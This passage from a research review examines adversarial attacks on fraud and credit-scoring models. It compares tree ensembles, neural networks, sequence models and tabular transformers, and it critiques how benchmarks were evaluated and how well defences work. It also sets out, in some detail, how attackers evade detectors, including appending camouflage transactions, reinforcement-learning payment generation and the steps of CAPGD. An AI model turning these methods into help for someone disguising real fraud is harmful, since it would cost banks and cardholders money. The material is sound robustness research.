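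XGBoost has the best unconstrained score on every dataset except IEEE-CIS, but on two of the other three its lead is weak evidence of robustness. On CCFD, the standard deviations are above 0.2 because the test sample contains only about ten frauds. On Lending Club, the attack left all three models below about 0.20, the score a random ranking would get. XGBoost's lead is clearest on Sparkov, which is a simulated dataset.

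On IEEE-CIS, the order reverses. The network scores best of the three under the unconstrained attack and worst after filtering. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that how constraints are treated can decide which model a bank would choose. That holds for a bank that reads the filtered scores as a measure of robustness, but they appear to measure something else.

The network's filtered PR-AUC is within 0.003 of its PR-AUC on unaltered records, which is 0.433 on IEEE-CIS, 0.308 on Lending Club and 0.626 on Sparkov. The benchmark must be putting the original record back whenever it rejects an altered one. Its gradient-based attack, CAPGD, produced essentially no valid records on IEEE-CIS, so filtering should have left nothing to score, yet the filtered PR-AUC is also 0.433.

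If so, XGBoost's filtered score of 0.548 is probably close to its clean score too. The reversal then means that XGBoost is better at detecting ordinary fraud on IEEE-CIS, while the network keeps a little more of its ability when an attacker can submit impossible records. A bank can't infer from either result which model would do better against an attacker who submits valid records.

### Enforcing the rules during the attack

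Filtering fails as a test because an attack that ignores the rules will almost never satisfy them by chance. For example, a 10,000-dollar loan over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of 332.14 dollars. If the attack lowers the amount to 9,500 dollars, the instalment must fall to 315.54 dollars. An unconstrained attack changes the two fields separately, so it might return an instalment of 320 dollars, and the filter would discard the record. An attacker who fills in a real application doesn't have this problem, because the lender calculates the instalment.

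Zeng and colleagues reproduce this by overwriting the instalment with the correct value after each step of the attack. For categories such as card brand, they set the largest value in the group to 1 and the rest to 0. The table gives the average number of records altered by CAPGD that both changed the network's prediction and satisfied every rule.

| Dataset | Filtered afterwards | Repaired at each step | Repaired and masked |
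|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Lending Club | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

On Lending Club, 2,832 is about a tenth of the 26,800 test loans. The mask increased the count even though it gives the attacker fewer features to change. The benchmark also reports what share of the changed predictions came from valid records, which helps to explain the increase. Without the mask the share was 73.2%, so about 2,830 predictions changed in total. With the mask the total was almost the same, but the share was 100%. The mask probably froze fields such as the number of open accounts, where changes had been breaking rules that the instalment repair doesn't fix.

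The same calculation for IEEE-CIS gives about 198 changed predictions without the mask and 4.3 with it. The mask removed nearly all the successful changes, valid or not, because the network relies mostly on fields that the attacker can't edit. A mask can therefore make an attack more realistic without weakening it, or remove almost everything the attack depended on. Evaluators can tell which applies only by running the attack with and without the mask.

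With ε = 0.1, the repair of categories always restores the original category, a side effect that Zeng and colleagues don't discuss. A column that holds a 1 can fall only to 0.9, and a column that holds a 0 can rise only to 0.1, so the original category always keeps the largest value. This means the attack can never switch a payment from one card brand to another, even though a thief with several stolen cards could. The constrained results for IEEE-CIS and Sparkov therefore leave out some changes that are easy to make.

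On Sparkov, this repair alone raised the network's PR-AUC under attack from 0.005 to 0.440, so most of the damage in the unconstrained test must have come from impossible mixtures of categories. The unconstrained Square Attack could produce such mixtures too, so its scores may be a poor guide to how the three families would compare on valid records. *FraudBench* does not test XGBoost alone under an attack that enforces the rules, which is the comparison a bank would most need.

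### Why 0.774 and 0.002 don't show that HopSkipJump is stronger

Zeng and colleagues also ran HopSkipJump on XGBoost. On CCFD, the model's PR-AUC was 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump. XGBoost's apparent robustness on card fraud may therefore disappear under a better attack.

However, Square Attack could not move any feature by more than 0.1, while the paper gives no budget for HopSkipJump. If the researchers scored every example that HopSkipJump returned, the two attackers had very different powers. In the earlier example of the 840-dollar payment, a budget of 0.1 lets Square Attack lower the amount only to 830 dollars, so it fails, while HopSkipJump lowers it to 800 and succeeds. That difference comes from the budget, so it doesn't show that either attack is better.

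An attack with no limit on how far it can move a payment can get nearly any fraud accepted and nearly any legitimate payment flagged, whatever the model. A PR-AUC of 0.002, about what a random ranking would get with 0.17% fraud, is therefore unsurprising. It would be more useful to know how far HopSkipJump had to move each payment. If most of the changes were below 0.1, Square Attack missed a serious weakness. If they were around 2, like the changes in *Foe for Fraud*, we can infer almost nothing from the result about small manipulations.

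On the other datasets, the two attacks gave similar results. XGBoost scored 0.060 under HopSkipJump and 0.037 under Square Attack on IEEE-CIS, and 0.185 and 0.179 respectively on Lending Club. The HopSkipJump figures come from two runs on IEEE-CIS and one on Lending Club because the attack takes so long to compute, and there is no result for Sparkov.

Rajhans and Khawarev compared the two attacks on a random forest and XGBoost, using budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations for both. Their four datasets cover phishing addresses, two collections of network intrusions and encrypted web traffic, so none concerns fraud. The table gives accuracy averaged over the budgets.

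| Dataset | Forest, Square Attack | Forest, HopSkipJump | XGBoost, Square Attack | XGBoost, HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing (48 features) | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 (43 features) | 0.184 | 0.844 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (10 features) | 0.482 | 0.517 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 (83 features) | 0.492 | 0.619 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

Square Attack did more damage than HopSkipJump in all eight cases, the opposite of the result on CCFD. But HopSkipJump had few queries. It ran for eight rounds with 20 random variations per round, whereas Chen and colleagues start with 100 and increase the number from there. Estimating a direction well takes more variations when there are more features, which fits the small gaps on the dataset with 10 features. The researchers also tested HopSkipJump on only 120 records and Square Attack on 300. A fair comparison would use the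 same records and limit on changes, and report success after equal numbers of queries.

Which tree ensemble looks better also depends on the attack. On UNSW-NB15, XGBoost is more robust than the forest under Square Attack but less robust under HopSkipJump. On HIKARI-2021, the order is reversed for both attacks. The lower figure for each model is the better guide to how easily it can fail. By that measure, the forest is more robust on three datasets, though only narrowly on two of them, and XGBoost is more robust on UNSW-NB15.

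Rajhans and Khawarev tested their feedforward network only with white-box attacks, so its scores can't be compared with those of the tree ensembles under Square Attack. The network averaged 0.692 under FGSM on UNSW-NB15, far above either ensemble under Square Attack, but this doesn't show that networks are sturdier. Rajhans and Khawarev left out query attacks on the network because they regard white-box attacks as strictly stronger, but Andriushchenko and colleagues report that Square Attack sometimes beat white-box attacks on standard image benchmarks.

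### Defences under the same attacks

*FraudBench* includes two defences besides adversarial training. One clips any numerical value more than three standard deviations from the mean before it reaches the network. The other replaces the network with the mixed ensemble. The table gives the PR-AUC under the masked attack that repairs each record, except on CCFD, which has no rules to enforce.

| Dataset | Undefended network | Network with clipping | Mixed ensemble |
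|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.598 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Clipping did not help on any of the datasets. An attack that moves each feature by 0.1 standard deviations rarely produces an extreme value, so clipping corrects almost nothing. It may also discard useful evidence, since an unusually large payment is sometimes what reveals a fraud.

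Adversarial training did best on the three datasets with rules. On IEEE-CIS and Lending Club, the adversarially trained network scored slightly higher under attack than the ordinary network with no attack. But Zeng and colleagues trained it on CAPGD examples and tested it with CAPGD at the same budget. They don't report testing it with Square Attack, which would have shown whether the protection extends to an attack that doesn't use gradients.

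The mixed ensemble's results are harder to explain. On IEEE-CIS it scored 0.030 while the network alone scored 0.412, although three different models would seem harder to fool at once than one. The ensemble also did worse under this restricted attack than under the unconstrained Square Attack (0.063). Extra restrictions can't make the same attack stronger, so the two figures must come from different methods. CAPGD can't differentiate XGBoost, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers attacked an ensemble that contains it.

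The attacks may have followed the gradient of the logistic regression and the network, producing examples that also fooled XGBoost. That would be important evidence of transfer to trees, but the benchmark never tests the network's adversarial examples on XGBoost alone, so it can't confirm this. Alternatively, the logistic regression or XGBoost may depend more than the network does on fields the attacker can change. The ensemble's low scores are a reason not to assume that mixing models makes a detector safer, but finding out which of the three models failed would require testing them separately.

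Query attacks can also supply training examples for trees. Rajhans and Khawarev used Square Attack to alter training records, enlarged the training set by a quarter with the altered records, and retrained their tree ensembles. On the phishing data, XGBoost's average accuracy under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its clean accuracy fell by only 0.001. The forest's average on UNSW-NB15 rose from 0.184 to 0.340, though it still classified only 7% of records correctly at the largest budget. The forest was already fairly robust on the phishing data, and its average there fell from 0.769 to 0.720 after retraining. The researchers suggest that their training examples, all made at the maximum budget, were too extreme for that model.

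### When every query is an attempted fraud

A bank can query its own model as often as it likes, but a fraudster has to submit a real payment each time, and a declined payment may get the card blocked. Chen and colleagues compare attacks after 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries per image, and even the smallest of these would mean 1,000 attempted payments to disguise a single fraud. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that ordinary query attacks suit card fraud badly for two other reasons. These attacks assume that the attacker knows the whole record, including summaries of the card's past use. They are also designed to keep each change small, which matters much less for payments than for images that people look at, because investigators see only the few payments that the system flags.

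Lunghi also discusses this problem in a paper on data markets. In a test under card fraud conditions, a naive attack that submits random samples did better than every existing attack tested. A detector that withstands the existing attacks may therefore still be easy to evade.

*Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* (2023) avoids queries by using a transfer attack, combined with semisupervised learning, which trains a model on both labelled and unlabelled records. On two real datasets, all six supervised detectors largely lost their ability to identify fraud, while two unsupervised detectors suffered less. Unsupervised detectors don't learn from fraud labels and typically flag whatever looks unusual, so a change that crosses a supervised model's boundary may leave a payment looking just as unusual. The smaller loss doesn't make them better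 detectors, since Banksealer, for example, missed most ordinary frauds before any attack.

Lunghi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Their attacker creates new payments instead of altering existing ones. It divides a payment's features into those it controls, those it knows but can't change, and those it can't see. A small neural network takes the known features as input and outputs a probability distribution over the controllable ones, from which the attacker draws a payment. The reward is 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if it doesn't. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, then adjusts the network to produce payments like the accepted ones more often.

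The targets were a random forest and a feedforward network, each paired with a rule that rejects a payment if any feature's value is among the 10% most extreme in the training data. For comparison, the researchers tested mimicry, which fits a simple statistical distribution to genuine payments and samples from it without learning from the detector's decisions. The table gives the share of payments accepted. The learning attacker's figures are averages over 4,000 attempts, and mimicry's are the best from several versions. The simulated data come from a card transaction generator, and the real data are CCFD.

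| Data and features the attacker controls | Forest, learning | Forest, mimicry | Network, learning | Network, mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Simulated, no history of card or merchant terminal | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Real, all | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Real, half (other half unseen) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Real, a quarter (half unseen) | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

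The second row is the most realistic, because a fraudster chooses the details of a payment but not the card's history or the merchant's terminal. The forest and the network caught almost the same share of ordinary simulated frauds (82% and 81%), but the learning attacker got 97% of its payments past the network and only 28% past the forest, barely more than mimicry did. The best version of mimicry in this setting draws values uniformly, which makes it close to the random control missing from the transfer studies, so the learning attacker's advantage against the network is real.

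A likely explanation is that in a network, a large enough change to one feature can outweigh the evidence from all the others. In a forest, each tree has a limited vote, and trees that mainly test the card's history will still vote for fraud whatever the amount. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

The attacker also took longer to learn to evade the forest. When it controlled every simulated feature, 15% of its first 300 payments got past the forest, compared with 72% for the network. The forest therefore declined about 255 of those payments and the network about 84, so a bank using the forest would have had more warning, and more chances to block cards, before the attack became effective.

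Lunghi and colleagues conclude that random forests are more robust than neural networks. Their results for the learning attacker support this, but their mimicry results are mixed. On the real data, mimicry succeeded more often against the forest than against the network in all eight settings tested. For example, when the attacker controlled half the features and couldn't see the rest, it succeeded 71% of the time against the forest and 41% against the network. A fraudster with a sample of genuine payments and only a few stolen cards would have done better against the forest.

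The real-data results also depend on an artificial set-up. CCFD's features are anonymised, so the researchers chose at random which ones the attacker could control. They also balanced every dataset so that half the training records were frauds. A detector trained on realistic data, where perhaps one payment in 600 is fraudulent, would have a different decision boundary, so the gap between the forest and the network could be larger or smaller.

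## Do the attacks work on recurrent and convolutional models of transaction sequences?

The detectors in the previous section score one fixed-length record at a time, with any history already summarized. A sequence model reads the transactions themselves, each with an amount, a time and a merchant category code, which identifies the type of business. White-box attacks can be very effective against these models. In the most detailed experiments so far, adding four to six transactions to a customer's history changed between 65% and 100% of a recurrent network's predictions. Attacks built using a different model had much less consistent effects. Almost all of this evidence comes from models that predict customers' ages, departures or loan defaults rather than fraud.

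### How a single transaction affects the score

Researchers call a recurrent network's running summary of the customer its state. Real states contain hundreds of numbers, but a single number is enough to show the mechanism:

hₜ = tanh(0.8hₜ₋₁ + xₜ)

Here hₜ is the state after transaction t, xₜ is a number that describes the transaction, and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Suppose the bank flags the customer if the final state, hₙ, is above 0.3.

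The formula feeds its own output back in, so the chain rule does not apply to it directly. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, solved this by unfolding the network, which means writing out one copy of the formula per transaction. The derivative of the loss with respect to transaction t is then a product:

∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂hₙ × (∂hₙ/∂hₙ₋₁ × … × ∂hₜ₊₁/∂hₜ) × ∂hₜ/∂xₜ

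The brackets hold one factor for each later transaction. In this network, each factor is 0.8(1 − h²), which is 0.6 when the state h is 0.5. With ten later transactions, the product is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006, so the gradient almost vanishes. The gradient for the last transaction doesn't shrink this way because no transactions follow it.

Large changes fade in the same way. A customer whose transactions all have x = 0.15 settles at a state of about 0.50, so the bank flags them. If they append a transaction with x = −0.85, the state drops to −0.42 and the bank no longer flags them. If that transaction had come ten places earlier, the final state would be 0.49 and the bank would still flag them. Even when appended last, the transaction works only temporarily, since five more ordinary transactions bring the state back above 0.3.

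This fading is weaker in many real models. The two common kinds of recurrent network, the LSTM and the GRU, have gates that control how much of the old state to keep. If a gate keeps each factor near 0.98, the product over ten transactions is still about 0.82. Some models also use a second network that reads the sequence backwards, so it reaches the earliest transactions last.

A convolutional network applies the same filter weights to every window of the sequence. For example, a filter with weights of −1 and 1 on two neighbouring payments responds to a sudden jump. For payments of 0.2, 0.3 and 6.0 (in hundreds of dollars), its responses are 0.1 and 5.7. The gradient for a payment is a sum over the few windows that contain it, so it does not shrink with the payment's distance from the end of the sequence.

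How much an appended payment helps the attacker depends on how the network combines the responses. If it averages them, appending a payment of 0.3 adds a response of −5.7 and lowers the average from 2.9 to 0.03. If it keeps only the largest response, appending payments cannot lower it from 5.7. The attacker would then have to trigger other filters whose responses count in the customer's favour.

### Discrete codes and fixed histories

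FGSM adds a small amount to each feature, which makes no sense for a merchant code such as 5411 (grocery shops), because 5411.1 isn't a code. However, sequence models look up a learned vector for each code, called an embedding, and the loss does have a derivative with respect to that vector.

One remedy is to take the gradient step in embedding space and switch to the valid code with the nearest embedding. Suppose the code for a jeweller has the embedding (0.0, 0.6), the code for a supermarket has (0.4, 0.1), and the loss rises as the first number increases and the second decreases. Moving each number by 0.5 leads to (0.5, 0.1), which is closest to the supermarket, so the attack replaces the code. Moving each by only 0.1 leads to (0.1, 0.5), which is still closest to the jeweller, so the code stays the same. The attack must also rescore the sequence after each replacement, because the new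 code's embedding can be far from the point where the gradient was computed.

Papernot and colleagues used a similar method on an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced about 9 of the 71 words in an average review with others from a 10,000-word dictionary, which made the network misclassify all of its roughly 2,000 training reviews. It had classified all of them correctly before the changes.

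In *Gradient-based adversarial attacks on categorical sequence models via traversing an embedded world*, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2020) embedded the whole sequence as one vector and used a second network, the decoder, to turn any such vector back into a list of valid codes. Their CASCADA attack follows the gradient of a surrogate's score plus a penalty for moving away from the original sequence, then decodes the result. Another version needs no gradient because it takes random steps and tends to keep those that fool the classifier with few edits.

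Sampling Fool is a simpler attack that uses a masked language model. The model learns to fill in hidden items from the items around them, so it can propose codes that would be plausible for a given customer. The attack hides some codes at random, draws many sets of replacements and keeps the set that most damages the surrogate's prediction. *Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attacks on Categorical Sequence Classifiers* (2020) treats plain sampling as a baseline and also adjusts the language model so that it proposes more damaging sequences.

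All these attacks can edit old transactions, which a customer cannot do. Fursov and colleagues point out that someone who wants a better credit score can't remove a transaction from the bank's records, only add more. An append-only attack stays within this limit because it only adds new transactions.

Appending suits a model that assesses a customer, but in card fraud the payment that the fraudster wants to disguise is usually the latest one, so any camouflage has to come before it. In the toy network, a fraudulent payment with x = 1.0 raises the state from 0.50 to 0.89. If the fraudster first makes the payment with x = −0.85, the fraudulent payment then brings the state to only 0.58, but the bank still flags it. The detector may also score the camouflage payments as they arrive.

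### The 2021 experiments on bank customers

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (Fursov, Morozov and colleagues, 2021) reports the most thorough tests of these methods, using customer data from three financial institutions. Two of the four tasks were to predict a customer's age band, and the others were to predict whether a customer would leave and whether a customer would default on consumer credit, so the tests did not cover fraud detection. The average number of transactions per history ranged from 42.5 to 268 across the datasets.

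The researchers trained GRU, LSTM and convolutional networks on the merchant codes and amounts. They used 65% of the data for target models and the other 35% for surrogates, which avoids the overlap in training records that may have inflated some transfer rates on tabular data. The attacker still had labelled records from the same institution, as in most of the transfer studies.

They compared six main attacks. Two used gradients to edit existing transactions, and one of these accepted only codes that a language model scored as plausible. A third, Sampling Fool, edited existing transactions without using gradients. The other three appended new transactions. One of them used gradients and two used sampling, with one of the sampling attacks adding the transactions all together and the other adding them one at a time.

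The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed when both surrogate and target were GRUs. The first figure in each cell is for the black-box attack and the second for the white-box attack. The gradient attack appended four transactions and the sampling attack appended two, except on credit default, where both appended six.

| Task | Customers | Clean accuracy | Edited by gradient | Appended by gradient | Appended by sampling |
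|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, first dataset | 29,973 | 0.562 | 51, 100 | 53, 100 | 51, 77 |
| Age, second dataset | 6,886 | 0.663 | 79, 99 | 81, 95 | 75, 85 |
| Customer leaving | 5,000 | 0.672 | 53, 91 | 54, 65 | 38, 47 |
| Credit default | 332,216 | 0.862 | 33, 98 | 56, 86 | 27, 20 |

These percentages are 1 minus the paper's "adversarial accuracy". The paper describes adversarial accuracy as the share of customers classified correctly after the attack, but its formula gives the share whose predictions stay the same, and its other figures fit the formula. A changed prediction is not always a new error, because the GRU misclassified 44% of customers in the first age dataset before the attack.

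The gradient attacks changed most predictions on every task with white-box access, and between a third and four-fifths of predictions without it. Using gradients to append transactions worked about as well as editing existing ones, and better on credit default, so preventing changes to past transactions gives a bank little protection. Restricting the attacks to plausible codes barely reduced their success, with black-box results within three percentage points of the unrestricted version.

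Fursov and colleagues claim that changing an average of at most two transactions fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. In the black-box tests from one GRU to another, only one attack with so few changes reached that rate, and only on the second age dataset, where appending two sampled transactions one at a time changed 88% of predictions. Other attacks with two or fewer changes changed between 38% and 75% of predictions in those tests. Two sampled transactions chosen with a GRU changed 91% of a convolutional network's predictions on the first age dataset. The study has no random control for these rates, so we can't tell how many predictions four arbitrary purchases would have changed.

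The appended transactions did not need to be expensive. On the first age dataset, appending a single transaction changed between 80% and 99% of predictions, with no clear trend across spending limits from 300 to 100,000. Four appended transactions changed only 53% in the black-box test, so these much higher rates probably come from white-box attacks. Longer histories were harder to attack, which makes sense because each new transaction is a smaller part of them.

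The next table gives the percentage of predictions changed by black-box attacks when the surrogate and target had different architectures. The attacks used gradients to choose which transactions to append.

| Task | GRU to GRU | Convolutional to LSTM | GRU to convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, first dataset | 53 | 70 | 98 |
| Age, second dataset | 81 | 20 | not reported |
| Customer leaving | 54 | 57 | 47 |
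| Credit default | 56 | 36 | 50 |

Fursov and colleagues conclude that attacks are markedly weaker when built on one architecture and used against another. This holds on the second age dataset, and on the credit default dataset for attacks from the convolutional network to the LSTM. On the first age dataset, however, both cross-architecture attacks worked better than the attack from one GRU to another. These comparisons use different targets, so some of the gaps may reflect how fragile each target was. They also suggest that appending transactions works because recurrent networks give more weight to the end of a sequence. That can't be the whole explanation, since appended transactions changed 98% of a convolutional network's predictions in one test, and the GRU also read each sequence backwards.

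Two defences worked well against most of these attacks. On the second age dataset, fine-tuning the model on about 15,000 adversarial examples restored most of its resistance to the attack that produced them, although Sampling Fool still had some success. A separate GRU, trained to tell attacked histories from real ones, detected appended transactions with 96.7% to 100% accuracy. Its accuracy against Sampling Fool was only 42% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The gradient attack was easy to spot because it kept appending the same few codes, many of which the customer had never used.

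Those detection rates come from test sets in which half the histories were attacked. If one customer in 1,000 were attacking, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine customers would raise about ten false alarms per attack. An attacker could also optimise against the detector. Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025), in *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, do this by following the gradient of

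L − α log D

where L is the target's loss, D is the detector's estimate of the probability that the input has been attacked, and α sets the importance of staying hidden. They report a better balance between damage and concealment than other attacks on recurrent, convolutional, transformer and state-space models. But their six datasets contain continuous measurements, such as power consumption, so the attack would still need a way to choose valid merchant codes.

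### Attacks between sequence models and models of summaries

A bank may run a recurrent network alongside a tree ensemble that uses summaries of the same transactions. In *Designing an attack-defense game*, Zaytsev, Kovaleva and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks transfer between the two kinds of model. They organised a competition on credit default, using a history of 300 transactions for each customer. Of these customers, 4% defaulted. An attack could replace up to ten transactions per customer, and each new amount had to be within the normal range for its merchant code.

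The main sequence model was a GRU. The tree ensemble used gradient boosting on about 400 features, mostly sums and averages for each merchant code. To attack either model, the researchers generated 1,000 possible replacements at each of ten steps and kept those that did the most damage. They also tried ten random replacements as a control, which the transfer studies on fraud and credit data lacked. The table gives the ROC AUC.

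| Target | No attack | Random changes | Attack built on GRU | Attack built on boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.704 | 0.701 | 0.396 | 0.692 |
| Boosted trees | 0.742 | 0.727 | 0.719 | 0.378 |

Each model collapsed under the attack built on it, but the attacks hardly transferred. In both directions, the transferred attack lowered the AUC by less than 0.01 more than random changes did. A gradient attack on the GRU was even more specific, with an AUC of 0.334 on the GRU and 0.741 on the trees. (The scores below 0.5 partly reflect that the attacks altered good payers as well as defaulters.)

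This is surprising because the trees had learned to imitate the predictions of an averaged version of the GRU. Evidently, two models can agree about ordinary customers and still have different weaknesses. Djilani and colleagues found much stronger transfer from networks to trees on loan data, but both of their models used the same features. Here the features differ, and a replacement that changes the GRU's output at a particular point in the history may barely change a customer's total spending at supermarkets.

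Transfer was somewhat stronger on a second task, predicting which customers would leave. Five changes chosen to fool the GRU lowered the boosted trees' AUC from 0.823 to 0.764, while a direct attack lowered it to 0.338. The published results for this task don't include random changes.

The competition results support the same conclusion. With full access to the GRU, the best of 58 participants reduced its AUC from about 0.69 to 0.25. When participants attacked one another's hidden models, AUC fell by about 0.05 on average. Zaytsev and colleagues conclude that concealing the model is the most effective defence. This fits their results, but concealment may protect much less against an attacker who can query the model repeatedly, as query attacks on tabular data have shown.

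Averaging the GRU's predictions over nine random samples, each containing 90% of a customer's transactions, was a simple defence that also did well. Its AUC was 0.705 under the attack built on the plain GRU and only slightly lower, 0.698, under a gradient attack on the averaged model itself. The defence was less effective on the customer-departure data, where AUC fell from 0.764 to 0.593 after five changes. The best defence on credit default combined boosted models with a filter that removed suspicious transactions, and its AUC never fell below 0.714.

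The only experiment here with fraud labels is in Fursov and colleagues' 2020 paper. It used medical insurance claims from 381,013 patients, of whom 1.5% had fraudulent records. The researchers built attacks on an LSTM and tested them on a logistic regression that used weighted counts of treatment codes and ignored their order. HotFlip, an existing attack that uses gradients to choose replacement codes, lowered the regression's ROC AUC by 0.778, while CASCADA lowered it by 0.131.

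HotFlip changed nearly half of each history, while Zaytsev and colleagues allowed changes to about 3%, so HotFlip's result may not show strong transfer from a sequence model to a model of summaries. A random walk through embedding space changed even more of each history and lowered the AUC by 0.566. Much of the damage may therefore come from the amount of editing. These attacks could also rewrite past doctor visits, which a patient or clinic could not normally do after the insurer had recorded them.

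### Transformers, and convolutions over columns

Recent work on transaction sequences has moved towards transformers, which can use any earlier transaction directly instead of carrying its information through every later state. *FraudTransformer* (2025) outperformed logistic regression, XGBoost and LightGBM in ROC AUC and PR-AUC on payment fraud data from the bank HSBC, and its best version encoded the timing of events. *EventGPT* (2026) provides public code and weights for a transformer trained on banking histories, so outside researchers could attack it without a bank's help.

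The order of transactions may matter more for some tasks than for others. Zaytsev and colleagues found that shuffling the transactions did not harm the GRU's predictions of credit default. *PersonaLedger* (2026), which uses simulated transactions, found that a standard transformer was competitive with specialised time-series models, and suggests that financial sequences may lack strong patterns over time. The gains from timing in *FraudTransformer* suggest that fraud may be different. If so, attacks on credit models could be a poor guide to where a fraud model is most sensitive.

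The closest recent test of an append-only attack on a transformer is in *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026), a paper on digital credentials. It used a language model with 7 billion parameters to rate a customer's knowledge of electronics out of 10, based on 20 real Amazon purchases. The attack used the model's output probabilities to choose extra purchases within a budget. Without an attack, the ratings differed from those of larger models by 0.45 points on average. The difference rose to 1.24 points with $20 of added purchases and 1.75 points with $100. Cheap additions can therefore influence a transformer too, although the attacker wanted a misleading rating and had no fraudulent payment to hide.

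*Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) reports that an ordinary transformer was 69.8% accurate under an FGSM-style attack with ε = 0.20, compared with 89.2% for a model combining a transformer with a graph network. The combined model had adversarial training, so the gap may have little to do with architecture. The attack changes input features directly, which is easier than finding a valid sequence of purchases.

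Some studies apply convolutional networks to an ordinary table, so the input is the columns of one record rather than a customer's successive transactions. A filter might then combine the amount, the hour and the card's age simply because those columns are adjacent. Reordering the columns would change which ones the filter combines without changing any information about the payment. Results on such a model are weak evidence about convolution over real transaction histories, where neighbouring items are consecutive events.

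Results from other fields may not carry over to transaction sequences. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) reports that under PGD at ε = 0.01, a convolutional network had an accuracy of 85.4% and an LSTM had 68.6%. At ε = 0.1, both fell below 30%. If each record is a row of summary features, as is common in intrusion detection, neither model was reading a sequence of events. PGD also shifts every input slightly, which is very different from adding a few purchases to a fixed history.

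### Combinations that remain untested

There seems to be no published test of whether adversarial examples built on a feedforward network fool a recurrent, convolutional or transformer model of transaction sequences. This is hard to test because the feedforward network takes summaries of a payment history as input, while the sequence model takes the transactions themselves. For example, an attack on the feedforward network might change the number of payments in the past 24 hours from five to two, but no new payment can reduce that count at that moment. Even when some history matches the altered summaries, many others may match them too, and the sequence model could score each one differently.

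The opposite direction is easier, because a researcher can alter the sequence and recalculate the summaries. The experiments on boosted trees and logistic regression did this, but neither targeted a feedforward network. An informative test would be to train a feedforward network and a GRU on the same customers, add the same transactions to both models' inputs, and compare the results with those from adding random transactions of the same number and value.

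Lunghi and colleagues note that only a handful of studies have examined attacks on card fraud detectors, and most of the sequence models studied predict something other than card fraud. No published experiment appears to measure how well a fraudster could disguise a payment from a sequence model by making other payments first, which is the version of the append-only attack that a card issuer would face.

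## Do the attacks work on transformers and other deep models for tabular data?

White-box attacks work very well against transformers for tabular data. In one large benchmark, they cut the share of loan defaults that two attention-based models caught from 67% and 70% to 0.4% and 8%. Two of the three feedforward networks tested did just as badly. Training on adversarial examples made more difference than the choice of architecture, although some of the gains researchers report come from a flaw in their tests.

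### How a transformer reads a table

A tabular transformer processes the columns of a single record, while the transformers in the previous section process a list of transactions. It first turns each column into a vector called a token. FT-Transformer, a common design, does this for a numerical value x by multiplying it by one learned vector, w, and adding another, b:

token = b + xw

For a categorical feature, such as the purpose of a loan, the transformer looks up the vector it learned for the given option. The attention layers then update each token with a weighted mix of all the tokens, so the token for income can include information from the token for loan amount.

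Every step from a numerical value to the prediction has a derivative. Suppose the scaled loan amount is 0.5, w is (1.0, 0.5) and b is (0.2, 0), so the token is 0.5w + b = (0.7, 0.25). If the derivative of the loss with respect to the token is (−0.3, 0.1), the derivative of the loss with respect to the amount is −0.3 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.25. The loss rises as the amount falls, so FGSM lowers the amount, as it would for a feedforward network.

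Other designs use attention differently. TabTransformer applies it only to categorical features and passes numerical values straight to the final feedforward network. TabNet uses attention at each of several steps to select which features to consider.

Categorical fields are harder to attack than numeric ones because there are no values between "car loan" and "home improvement". An attacker can take a gradient step on the token's vector and then switch to the category whose vector is nearest the result, as some attacks on merchant codes do. Preprocessing can also block the gradient. If a lender sorts incomes into bands of 10,000 dollars, raising an income from 52,000 to 53,000 dollars doesn't change the model's input, so the derivative with respect to income is zero, as it is inside a tree's box.

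### CAPGD: gradient steps that respect the rules

PGD keeps a change within its budget but ignores the rules that link features. An earlier attack, CPGD, added the rules to the loss:

L′(x) = L(f(x), y) − Σ penaltyᵢ(x)

Each penalty is zero when the record satisfies the rule and grows with the violation. For example, a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts, so the penalty could be the larger of 0 and open − total. If the attack raises open accounts to 13 when the total is 12, the penalty is 1, and following its gradient to reduce it lowers open accounts and raises the total.

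CPGD rarely succeeded. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, suspected that its fixed schedule of step sizes was one cause, and that it could get stuck among invalid records. Their replacement, CAPGD, works as follows:

1. It runs from two starting points, the original record and a random point within the budget.
2. It computes the gradient of L′, takes a step of size η, which is initially twice the budget, and projects the result back into the budget as PGD does.
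3. It combines this step with the previous one, giving them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. This is called momentum, and it stops the attack from zigzagging.
4. It repairs every rule that fixes one feature in terms of others, such as the one for a loan's monthly instalment.
5. At set checkpoints, it halves η if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised L′, or if the best value of L′ has not improved since the last checkpoint at the same step size.

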